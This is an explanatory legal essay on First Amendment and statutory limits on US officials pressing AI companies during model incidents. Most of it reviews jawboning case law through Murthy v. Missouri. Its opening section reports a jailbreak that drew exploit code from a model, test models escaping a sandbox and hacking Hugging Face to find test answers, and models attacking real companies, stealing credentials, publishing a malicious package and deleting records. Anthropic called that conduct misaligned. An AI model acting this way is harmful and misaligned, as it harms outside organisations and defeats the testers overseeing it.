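# Legal limits on US government coordination with AI companies during fast-moving model incidents

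## What a model incident is, and which legal questions it raises

A model incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a way around its safeguards, causes or threatens serious harm and calls for a response within hours or days. Private companies build and run the most capable American models, so the response usually begins with a conversation between officials and a company. Officials may warn the company, ask it to switch something off, or sometimes order it to act. US law limits what they may do in that conversation. The First Amendment bars them from using threats to make a private firm suppress protected speech. Statutes set which agencies may give orders and what those orders may cover, and the rules on who may sue determine whether a court can review the exchange. Lawyers call informal government pressure jawboning. Most of the case law on it concerns older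 intermediaries, such as booksellers and social media platforms.

### Bypasses, dangerous capabilities and harmful acts

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to try to prevent harmful use of a model. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past them. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says this finding led the government to impose export controls and the company to suspend the model.

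Jailbreaks vary widely in severity. In a draft severity scale, Anthropic proposed grading them from 0 to 4 based on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they make possible, and how easily others could find and use the technique. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw. The industry has not yet agreed on a scale, so an official who hears only that someone has jailbroken a model knows very little about how serious the incident is.

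A model can also prove more dangerous than its developer expected without any bypass or misbehaviour. Semafor reported that Anthropic held off on releasing one model because it could endanger cyber defences. A similar discovery led to the weaknesses in current cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. In such cases there may be no victim yet, and the decision is mostly about release.

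In the remaining kind of incident, a model does harm that nobody asked it to do. Until the summer of 2026, this concern was largely theoretical.

### The models that entered real systems

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides secret information on a machine in a made-up network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. To measure this ability accurately, testers often run the model without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, which is safe only if the exercise has no connection to outside systems.

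In July 2026, AI models escaped containment during testing at OpenAI. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch software from outside, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the testing.

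OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spanning six of 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had written in every prompt that the exercise had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left a connection open.

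In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a made-up company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It opened an email account, registered with PyPI (the public registry for Python software) and uploaded a malicious package under the missing name. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model used to gain further access. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then ended the attack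 when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic initially judged, on July 30, that these were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as their developer intends. It withdrew that judgement on September 9. Its researchers had re-run parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence and found that stronger hints that the target was real did little to change the model's conduct. The model stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The researchers described the behaviour as misaligned, a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness. They also reported that the first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, and that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. The July report came out within a week of the discovery, and officials who have to act in the first days of an incident will usually be working from a similarly early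 account that may later change.

Meta's incident became public on August 5. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems during one of Irregular's tests, and that Meta learned of it from Irregular. Google's incidents became public in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described three break-ins by Gemini in May, also during an Irregular test. In one, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials from a public repository. It stopped each time when it found that the company was real.

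A government can also run the test itself. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a list of these cases, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute on its late July trial. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, including some aimed at real people. These actions failed.

### Who learned of it, and who had to be told

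Anthropic identified its three incidents on July 24 and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents. Irregular told Google in late July about events in May. Google's security team contacted the affected companies, but the public learned of the events only on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* had inquired. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports Google's position that the hacks did not require public disclosure.

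No federal statute specific to AI incidents contradicted Google. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) noted that Congress had passed no law on what counts as an AI incident or how to report one. The European Union does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

California has a reporting law, in force since January 1, 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they see an imminent threat of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025). The threshold is high. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights. At a hearing on August 10, an official of the governor's emergency office, which receives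 the reports, testified that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, which reported the testimony, adds that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases either. Lawyers at LawAI, however, considered the answer "far from clear" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The emergency office reads the law narrowly for now, but California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the hack and could read it differently.

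So the federal government depended on what companies chose to tell it. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding what to report, when and how.

### What a company can do within hours

A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that together determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Most leading American developers keep their weights private and sell access to models running on computers that they or their cloud partners control, so they can cut off that access. In June, Anthropic cut off Fable 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A developer that has published its weights cannot call back the copies people have downloaded, so it cannot comply if an official asks it to "take the model down."

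Without switching a model off, a company can adjust its classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A developer can retrain a classifier without retraining the model behind it, so this is the usual repair for a jailbreak. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The repaired model returned on July 1, 19 days after the export controls arrived on June 12.

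A developer can also limit access through staged release, in which it gives a model to a small, trusted group first or with fewer safeguards. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but the public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and selected organisations got Mythos 5 for defensive work. In an emergency, a company can shrink the trusted group or keep a new model limited to it for longer.

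These choices matter in law because some restrict far more than others. A classifier aimed at one technique affects a few users and a narrow range of output, whereas a suspension stops every lawful use of the model along with the dangerous one.

### Who speaks for the government

President Trump set out many of the federal roles in June 2026 in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The table also lists each body's ordinary powers over a private developer.

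| Body | Part in a model incident | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security | Controls exports of sensitive technology | Can require licences and punish violations |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce | Tests frontier models and their safeguards | Advises |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Warns of threats and helps with defence | Mainly advises; its binding directives go to civilian federal agencies |
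| National Security Agency (NSA), in the Department of War | Runs classified tests; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Advises; the designation leads into a voluntary framework |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Coordinates cyber policy | Advises |
| White House science office | Advises the president on technology | Advises |
| Justice Department | Investigates and prosecutes computer crime | Can seek punishment in court |

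The voluntary framework lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. However, the order leaves powers under other laws untouched, and the export controls on Fable 5 came ten days after the president signed it.

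The last column of the table also understates the weight of an adviser's call, because a company that takes the call will think about who the adviser works for. CAISI cannot penalise anyone, but it belongs to the same department as the bureau that can. The National Cyber Director works for the president, who commands every agency in the list. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in October a White House task force gave the job of designing an incident-reporting process to Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, which is also a large buyer of technology.

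### Notice, request and order

Officials who contact a company can give notice, make a request, or issue an order. They give notice when they share facts, for instance that a jailbreak is circulating or that a model's traffic has turned up in a hospital's network, and leave the decision to the company. They make a request when they ask for an action that the company may decline. They issue an order when they require an action under a legal power, with a penalty if the company disobeys.

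On August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for full transcripts of the Muse Spark incident, and whether and when it had notified any federal agency. She set a deadline of September 7, but a single senator has no power to compel a reply. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten practices that CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in October. These practices are a request to the whole industry, and the agencies call them voluntary, whereas the June export controls were an order.

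Other government messages are harder to classify as requests or orders. In early October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's public website. The White House task force responded that developers must disclose and remedy such incidents, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation. Its statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Unless officials can point to a statute behind it, the demand is legally a request, although it is worded as an order and few companies would want to be the first to test its legal force.

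A government message can be threatening even if it only states facts. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer writing for the Knight Institute (2023), distinguishes factual statements that merely help a platform decide what to do from those that imply liability if it does nothing, such as a Justice Department message identifying sources of fentanyl. She also asks whether the speaker has the authority to carry out the threat.

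### Why the First Amendment binds officials and not companies

The First Amendment names only Congress, but courts apply it to the whole federal government and to the states. It restrains governments because they can fine and imprison people for what they say, which a private company cannot do. If Anthropic's classifier blocks a lawful question about computer security, the user can go to a competitor but has no First Amendment claim against Anthropic. The company may itself have speech rights. Keller cites a US court's ruling that the Chinese search engine Baidu had a First Amendment right to set its editorial policy, even one that followed the Chinese government's wishes.

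The legal position changes if an American official caused the refusal. Keller writes that social media users might have no claim against Facebook but still have one against the FBI. Otherwise the government could use private pressure on a company to achieve what the Constitution forbids it to do by law. In some cases, courts therefore ask whether a company's decision was really the government's, which would make it state action.

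A judge reviewing an official's contact with an AI company has four questions to settle. The first is whether the official threatened, openly or implicitly, consequences for refusing. The second is whether the contact affected speech. A demand to close an open network port plainly differs from a demand that a model stop answering a class of questions, but much of what officials want in an incident lies between the two. The third is whether the official had legal authority for the demand and used it as the statute requires. The fourth is who can sue, the company or its users. The company may prefer to stay on good terms with its regulators, and its users may never learn that the official contacted it.

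## How courts tell persuasion from coercion

The First Amendment's ban on government threats still lets officials criticise a company, argue with it and ask it for help. The line between persuasion and coercion is fine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), and the Supreme Court has drawn it mainly in two cases, about paperback books and insurance.

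### The Rhode Island book lists

In 1956 the Rhode Island legislature created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its members could educate the public about indecent publications, investigate, and recommend prosecutions, but they could not ban a book or charge anyone. They sent distributors lists of the books and magazines they had voted "objectionable" for young readers. By January 1960 they had listed 106 publications, including issues of *Playboy* and the novel *Peyton Place*.

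The U.S. Supreme Court case *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) arose from at least 35 notices that a state commission sent to one wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons. The notices came on official stationery and usually thanked Silverstein in advance for his cooperation. The first told him that police chiefs had the same list of titles and that the state's attorney general "will act for us in case of non-compliance." Another said that cooperation would remove the need to recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon after a notice arrived to ask what he had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles, sent staff to collect unsold copies from shops, and returned them to the publishers. He testified that he did so "rather than face the possibility of some sort of a court action". Four New York publishers sued.

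The U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Silverstein's compliance was not voluntary, reversing Rhode Island's highest court, which had ruled for the commission. The state argued that Silverstein had been free to say no, and in a narrow sense he had, since refusing would have broken no law. But the Court looked at how the notices worked in practice. "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats," Justice William Brennan wrote. The commission had worded the notices almost as orders, the distributor reasonably took them that way, and police visits followed.

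Brennan's deeper objection was that the commission had bypassed the courts. To convict a bookseller, prosecutors would have had to prove at trial that a book was obscene, and the attorney general conceded that several of the listed books were not. The commission got the listed books off the shelves without a trial, a hearing for the publisher or review by a judge. It gave no reasons for listing a title. Its stated concern was young readers, yet adults lost access as well. The Court treated this as a prior restraint, a government restriction that stops expression before it takes place and that courts presume unconstitutional.

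The Court still allowed police and prosecutors to talk privately with a distributor if their real purpose was to help it obey a valid law. It also distinguished an older case about a state official who had published specifications for weighing scales, because that bulletin was purely advisory. Justice Tom Clark agreed with the result but thought the Court should have told Rhode Island what standards it had to meet. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the lone dissenter, complained that the commission was now "in the dark" about what it could still do.

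The Court then did not return to the subject for six decades. Genevieve Lakier, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, describes in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) how the lower courts developed tests that contradicted each other in the meantime.

### The New York regulator and the NRA

The events behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) began in 2017, when Maria Vullo, head of the New York department that regulates insurers and banks, opened an ordinary investigation into insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. One product, Carry Guard, broke New York law because it covered intentional criminal acts. On February 14, 2018, a gunman murdered 17 students and staff at a school in Parkland, Florida, and several large companies then cut ties with the NRA.

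The rest comes from the NRA's complaint. On February 27, Vullo met senior executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and told them she wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA. She went through technical violations in the New York market that had nothing to do with the NRA, and said she would be less interested in pursuing them as long as Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent guidance letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their relationships with the NRA and manage their "reputational risks". In a press release the same day, she urged companies to join those that had already left. Within three weeks two other firms, Lockton and Chubb, had signed settlements in which they admitted violations, accepted fines of $7 million and $1.3 million respectively, and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones.

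The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ordered the case dismissed. It considered the letters even-handed and the Lloyd's meeting a normal negotiation between a regulator and a firm that had broken the law. The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the appeals court had looked at each event in isolation, even though the private meeting affected how an insurer would read the public letters. Under the Court's test, a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, a reasonable person could understand as a threat of adverse government action made to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech.

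The Court ruled on the pleadings, so it assumed the NRA's allegations were true. The NRA would still have had to support them with evidence at trial, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out. In 2025 the Second Circuit dismissed the suit again without a trial, this time because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages where the law was not clearly established. *Vullo* is therefore useful for working out what a complaint must contain, but it gives little guidance on how much proof is enough.

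### The four factors

Several appeals courts consider four factors: the official's word choice and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this list in *Vullo* as a useful, though not exhaustive, guide, and no single factor decides a case.

To assess tone, judges start with the official's wording. The Rhode Island commission wrote of an "order" to the police and of "non-compliance", as if to a subordinate. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, surveyed the case law for the Knight Institute before the Supreme Court decided *Vullo*. He found courts readier to see coercion when an official singles out specific speech than when the official disapproves of a broad category. They are less likely to see it when the official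 argues for the request and attaches no penalty. Repeated follow-up also counts, because it makes the first request look mandatory. Using a channel that the company itself opened looks less threatening. California election officials once reported posts through a portal that Twitter had created because it valued outside input, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, found no coercion. However, mild wording will not rescue an official whose other conduct is threatening, as with Vullo, whose letters only "encouraged" insurers to act.

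Authority matters because people find it harder to ignore someone who can hurt them. Sotomayor's example was that a local group in New York would react differently to a strongly worded letter from a federal prosecutor than to one from an out-of-state school board. Courts can assess authority mostly by looking up what the official has the power to do. Vullo could investigate any insurer in the state, refer it for prosecution, bring civil charges and negotiate large fines.

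Officials without direct power over a company can also coerce it. In 2003 the Second Circuit allowed a claim against the borough president of Staten Island, who disliked a religious group's anti-gay billboards. He had no control over the billboard company, but he reminded its president in a letter of the "substantial economic benefits" the company drew from the borough. The judges thought a jury could find an implied threat in the letter. By the same reasoning, a call from CAISI could carry a threat if the caller alluded to the export-control officials in the same department.

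Evidence of how a company understood the government's message often comes from inside the company. Silverstein testified about his fear of court. Lloyd's board minutes recorded the view that New York's investigation had turned guns into a regulatory and legal matter. Executives sometimes deny that they gave in to pressure, and judges need not believe them. Lakier recounts a 1976 case in which the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had pressed television networks to keep sex and violence out of early-evening programmes. Network executives testified that the decision was theirs alone. The trial judge gave more weight to what the chairman had written at the time, although a higher court later vacated the ruling on other grounds.

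The Second Circuit called the last factor, a reference to adverse consequences, perhaps the most important. The clearest evidence is a mention of prosecution, an investigation, a licence or a contract, but an official need not spell out the penalty. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. Sotomayor, borrowing from the federal government's brief, saw no constitutional difference between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way". Bad publicity is weaker evidence. In a 1991 case that *Penthouse* and *Playboy* brought, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., doubted that officials violate anyone's rights by criticising or embarrassing a business without threatening a sanction. Greene suggests that officials tell the company that the decision is its own and that it will not be penalised for refusing. Courts tend to accept such a disclaimer if it is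 genuine.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the *Vullo* opinion but warned lower courts not to rely too heavily on the factors. He thought the Second Circuit went wrong partly because it broke its analysis into separate parts. A judge who scores each factor and totals the results could miss a threat that is visible only in the sequence of events.

### Why a valid law is no defence

Vullo's best argument was that the insurers had broken the law. Regulators exist to pursue violations, and they can't do that without threatening penalties. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that she could enforce insurance law but could not use it to punish the NRA for its advocacy. Rhode Island's obscenity law was also valid, and some of the listed publications may well have violated it.

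A demand that bears little relation to the violation is strong evidence that the official wanted something other than compliance with the law. If a regulator tells an insurer to stop selling illegal policies or pay a fine, the insurer can avoid the fine by obeying insurance law. In the NRA's account, Lloyd's could avoid penalties for unrelated violations by dropping gun groups, although nothing indicated that gun groups other than the NRA had unlawful policies. The NRA also alleged that organisations such as the New York State Bar Association offered similar insurance, and that Vullo promised to ignore the underwriters behind those policies.

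Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cautioned in a separate opinion that a court finding coercion must still ask whether it violated someone's free speech rights, because all law enforcement involves some coercion. The answer is almost automatically yes when officials pressure a bookseller or a billboard company to drop someone's message, because those businesses distribute speech. Insurers do not, and Jackson thought the NRA's claim might fit better under the rules on retaliation, which apply when officials punish a person or company for protected speech. Those rules generally require proof that the official would not have acted without the retaliatory motive.

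An official with the necessary statutory power may coerce a developer into stopping a model that is attacking other people's computers. A First Amendment problem arises if the official uses that power to suppress what the developer or its users want to say.

### A sheriff and a senator

In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, tried to shut down the adult section of Backpage.com, a classified advertising website that he blamed for sex trafficking. He wrote to Visa and MasterCard on official letterhead, demanding that they "cease and desist" from processing payments for the site's advertisements. He cited the federal money-laundering statute and reminded them of their duty to report suspicious transactions. He and his staff then called to warn that he would hold a press conference about the companies' ties to sex trafficking if they did not act at once. Both companies stopped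 processing payments for Backpage.

The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, held in *Backpage v. Dart* that the sheriff had violated the First Amendment. As Lakier points out, Dart had no power to prosecute the federal crimes he mentioned, and executives at the card companies denied that he had coerced them. The judges thought a prosecution unlikely, but reasoned that companies still do not like to hear from a law enforcement official that he will "sic the feds on them". They added that a threat is unlawful even if its target ignores it.

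By contrast, the Ninth Circuit found no coercion in *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), which concerned a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Amazon about a COVID-19 book she considered dangerous misinformation. Warren objected to the way Amazon promoted such books and warned vaguely of possible legal consequences. The court reasoned that she was a single legislator "removed from the relevant levers of power", and that Amazon could not reasonably have believed she alone could turn the government against it. It added that a similar letter from a prosecutor might be inherently coercive, as Greene notes in his Knight Institute survey.

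Both officials alluded to the law. Dart told the companies to stop and kept pressing them by telephone, whereas Warren made an argument about public health, writing that conspiracy theories had led to "untold illnesses and deaths". The biggest difference was that Dart, a sheriff, worked in law enforcement and Warren, a senator, did not. This distinction is a little awkward because neither could bring a federal prosecution, but a company could easily imagine federal prosecutors listening to a sheriff.

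### Bright lines or context

In *Bantam Books*, the Authors League of America asked the Court to forbid official lists of objectionable books, with or without a threat. The Court did not adopt this rule, which would have been easy to apply but would also have silenced officials who only wanted to give an opinion.

Some lower courts later favoured officials by requiring a threat of a certain strength before they would find coercion, and Lakier gives several examples. In 1984 the Third Circuit ruled for the town of New Hope, Pennsylvania, whose manager had asked a bank to remove billboards from its land. The bank admitted that it wanted to stay in the council's good graces. But the town could threaten nothing worse than proceedings under a zoning ordinance that it had not yet drafted, and the court thought this too weak to be coercive. In the *Penthouse* case, a Justice Department commission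 had written to 7-Eleven and other retailers that a witness had identified them as sellers of pornography. Many of them immediately stopped selling *Penthouse* and *Playboy*. The magazines lost because the commission had not threatened to prosecute. Officials can follow such a rule fairly easily, but they can also learn to keep their pressure just below the threshold.

Lakier argues that *Vullo* ended this approach. On her reading, officials may never use informal threats or promises to get around the First Amendment's limits on their formal powers, even if the threat is small or fails. She calls the rule categorical, though a court still has to examine the context to decide whether there was a threat.

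She argues for strictness largely on the basis of incentives. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy pressed steel companies to hold down their prices, but they raised them again within a year because obeying was expensive. In 1971 the FCC circulated a list of 22 songs with supposed drug references, after hinting that stations playing such music could lose their licences. Stations across the country dropped the songs, since no single song mattered much to their business. A company that carries other people's speech usually loses very little by removing one item, so a weak threat may be enough. Officials often make these threats by telephone or in private meetings, so judges have trouble measuring how much force they used.

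Such a strict rule faces serious objections. Harlan thought distributors could defend their books in court without great hardship. The Third Circuit worried about private choice, because a business may want to please its community and judges should not treat every such decision as the government's. Vullo argued that regulators would become afraid to speak. Lakier accepts that her rule may discourage some useful guidance, but answers that officials can protect themselves by explaining their legal reasoning and being clear about what powers they have.

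Lakier's reading also goes somewhat further than the opinion. Sotomayor wrote that the Court was not breaking new ground, and she cited both the New Hope case and the *Penthouse* case without criticising either. The Court did not have to decide whether a failed threat violates the First Amendment, because the insurers in the NRA's complaint had complied. Lakier expects that some judges may confine *Vullo* to its facts.

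Greene, in his Knight Institute essay, thinks the grey area is unavoidable because the law covers implied threats as well as open ones, and implied threats depend on context. He would therefore put the burden on the government to make sure its messages are clearly not coercive, and have judges find coercion in close cases. His proposal would give officials a strong reason to be careful, but under *Vullo* the plaintiff still has to show the threat.

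### What urgency changes

Neither *Bantam Books* nor *Vullo* contains an exception for emergencies. Rhode Island was responding to a national panic about juvenile crime, and Vullo met the Lloyd's executives 13 days after the Parkland murders. The Court did not weigh the seriousness of the problem against the harm to speech in either case. An official who threatens an AI company into suppressing protected speech cannot count on a judge to excuse the threats because the model was dangerous.

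Urgency matters at an earlier step, when the judge decides whether there was a threat. The judge considers how a reasonable recipient would understand the message in context, which includes any imminent danger. Suppose an official from CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, calls a developer at two in the morning and says that its model is inside a hospital's network and must be shut off now. The same tone in a routine complaint might suggest that the developer would face consequences for refusing, but during an attack the danger to patients is enough to explain it. Repeated calls also seem less threatening during an attack, because the official may only want to know whether it has stopped.

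This argument applies the *Vullo* standard to a kind of case the Supreme Court has not decided, and it helps officials mainly when courts consider tone. Officials have the same legal powers at any hour. If the caller adds that the company's export licences are coming up for review, the hospital's situation does not explain that remark. Haste can also make a message more coercive, because an executive with an hour to decide may be unable to reach a lawyer, check the official's facts or find out whether the company is allowed to refuse.

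The scope of a request is also evidence. Rhode Island's commission set out to protect young readers, but it also kept books from adults. An official who cites one jailbreak to request the suspension of a whole model invites similar suspicion, unless no narrower measure would work in time. If the developer fixes the fault within days and the official still insists on the restriction, a court would have little reason to interpret that later demand in light of the earlier emergency.

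## The lawsuits over government contacts with social media platforms

On March 18, 2024, the Supreme Court heard both the NRA's case and a much larger dispute about informal government pressure. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had spent years pressing Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The case was called *Missouri v. Biden* in the lower courts and *Murthy v. Missouri* in the Supreme Court. While Maria Vullo had pressed a few insurers over several weeks, here dozens of officials repeatedly emailed, telephoned and met the same companies, which is closer to how agencies now deal with AI developers. The litigation lasted almost four years and ended without a final ruling on whether the contacts were lawful.

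### What the officials told the platforms

The platforms had rules against false information before these officials contacted them. Facebook started fact-checking misleading claims about elections in 2016, began removing some false health claims in 2018, and was deleting posts about supposed COVID-19 cures by January 2020. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett reviewed the government's contacts agency by agency.

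The White House was the most aggressive. In March 2021 Andy Slavitt, an adviser on the pandemic response, told Facebook that "internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it". A few weeks later Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy, complained that Facebook had demoted a video instead of removing it: "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". In public, White House spokespeople brought up antitrust law and Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. On July 15 Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory urging platforms to change their algorithms and penalise repeat offenders. The next day President Biden told reporters that the platforms were "killing people".

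Other agencies were milder. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) met with platforms and pointed out examples of false claims, but Facebook had approached the agency first, and platforms often asked it to check specific claims. Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI warned companies that Russia might leak hacked material, and some then banned such posts. CISA forwarded other people's reports of false election posts, a practice known as switchboarding. It typically told the companies that it would take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", based on what they decided.

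### From a broad injunction to a narrower one

Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022 in a federal court in western Louisiana, and the users joined that August. Three of the users were doctors who had questioned lockdowns and mandates. The others were Jim Hoft, who runs the news site Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, who campaigned against mask and vaccine mandates. Judge Terry Doughty allowed them extensive discovery, and the record exceeded 26,000 pages.

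On July 4, 2023, Judge Doughty of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. The order, *Missouri v. Biden* (2023), applied to whole agencies and to named officials, starting with the health secretary. It barred them from contacting platforms for the purpose of "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech. Doughty wrote that the evidence so far depicted "an almost dystopian scenario". The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented some of the users, quoted that line when it announced the ruling (NCLA, 2023).

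Doughty still allowed officials to tell platforms about criminal activity and threats to national security, Fortune (2023) reported. According to The Daily Signal's *ORDER UPHELD*, they could also report malicious cyber activity and criminal efforts to suppress votes or influence elections. But before contacting a platform, an official had to know whether a post fell under one of these exceptions or was protected speech. The same post can be both a security concern and protected speech, because foreign influence campaigns often amplify what Americans have said.

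In September, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, narrowed the injunction in *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023). It removed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases because the institute's officials did not appear to have communicated with the platforms at all. It also removed the State Department because it had seen no evidence that the department did more than educate platforms about the "tools and techniques" of foreign actors. For the remaining defendants, the court replaced the ban on urging and encouraging with an order not to "coerce or significantly encourage" platforms to suppress protected speech, which meant officials could again make simple requests.

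The judges concluded that the White House and the Surgeon General's office had probably coerced and significantly encouraged the platforms. They concluded the same about the FBI, on much weaker evidence of threats. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024) records the department's objection that the judges could not call the FBI's messages "plainly threatening in tone or manner". The judges had relied on the FBI's authority over the platforms. By that reasoning, an agent's polite request could be unlawful largely because of who sent it.

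The Fifth Circuit found that the CDC had significantly encouraged the platforms but had not coerced them. It later reached the same conclusion about CISA, despite that agency's disclaimers, and added CISA to the injunction on October 3 (Konnath, 2023, *5th Circ. Extends Ban On Biden Social Media Work To CISA*).

### Why the plaintiffs lost in the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in October 2023 and reversed the Fifth Circuit on June 26, 2024, by six votes to three. It held only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. It therefore did not decide whether the officials' contacts with the platforms were lawful. Barrett wrote in a footnote that the Court took no view on whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test for state action.

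The plaintiffs' main difficulty was traceability, the link between their injuries and the officials' conduct, because the platforms had removed the posts and were not defendants. The lower courts had dealt with this by describing a general campaign of pressure and treating every removal as partly its result. Barrett instead required a plaintiff to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic, and that the platform had then restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic.

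Most of the claims failed when she checked them this way. Hoft blamed an FBI warning about hacked material for Twitter's action in December 2020 over a post about Hunter Biden. But Twitter had acted under its rule against sharing intimate images without consent, and Hoft's brother had written the post. Two of the doctors complained about Twitter and LinkedIn but relied on messages between the White House and Facebook.

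Barrett also found apparent errors in Doughty's account of the facts. Doughty wrote that Twitter had set up a "streamlined process for censorship requests" for the White House. In the record he cited, an official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating the president's granddaughter, and Twitter had told the official about a portal for reporting similar problems.

Hines came closest to linking a platform's restrictions to government contacts. In May 2022 Facebook restricted her account for posting an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers, a little over a year after the CDC had warned Facebook about unsubstantiated claims of side effects. But Facebook had begun limiting the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House contacts and most of the CDC's, so it evidently had its own reasons for restricting her.

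The plaintiffs wanted an injunction, which can only prevent future harm, so even with proof of a past link they needed to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict them again. By the time Hines joined the case, the White House's messages about COVID-19 had become infrequent, the CDC had stopped its meetings, and CISA had stopped switchboarding. The FBI was still working with platforms, but Hoft could only guess that it would one day flag a theme he wanted to write about and that a platform would remove his post for that reason.

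An order against the officials might not have helped anyway. Facebook was free to keep a policy it had first adopted under pressure, and it was still restricting Hines's posts in the spring of 2023, as the government wound down its pandemic measures.

The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear what other people would have posted. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over the removal of anyone's posts. She required the listener to have a specific connection to the speaker, as professors did when they challenged the denial of a visa to a foreign scholar they had invited to a conference.

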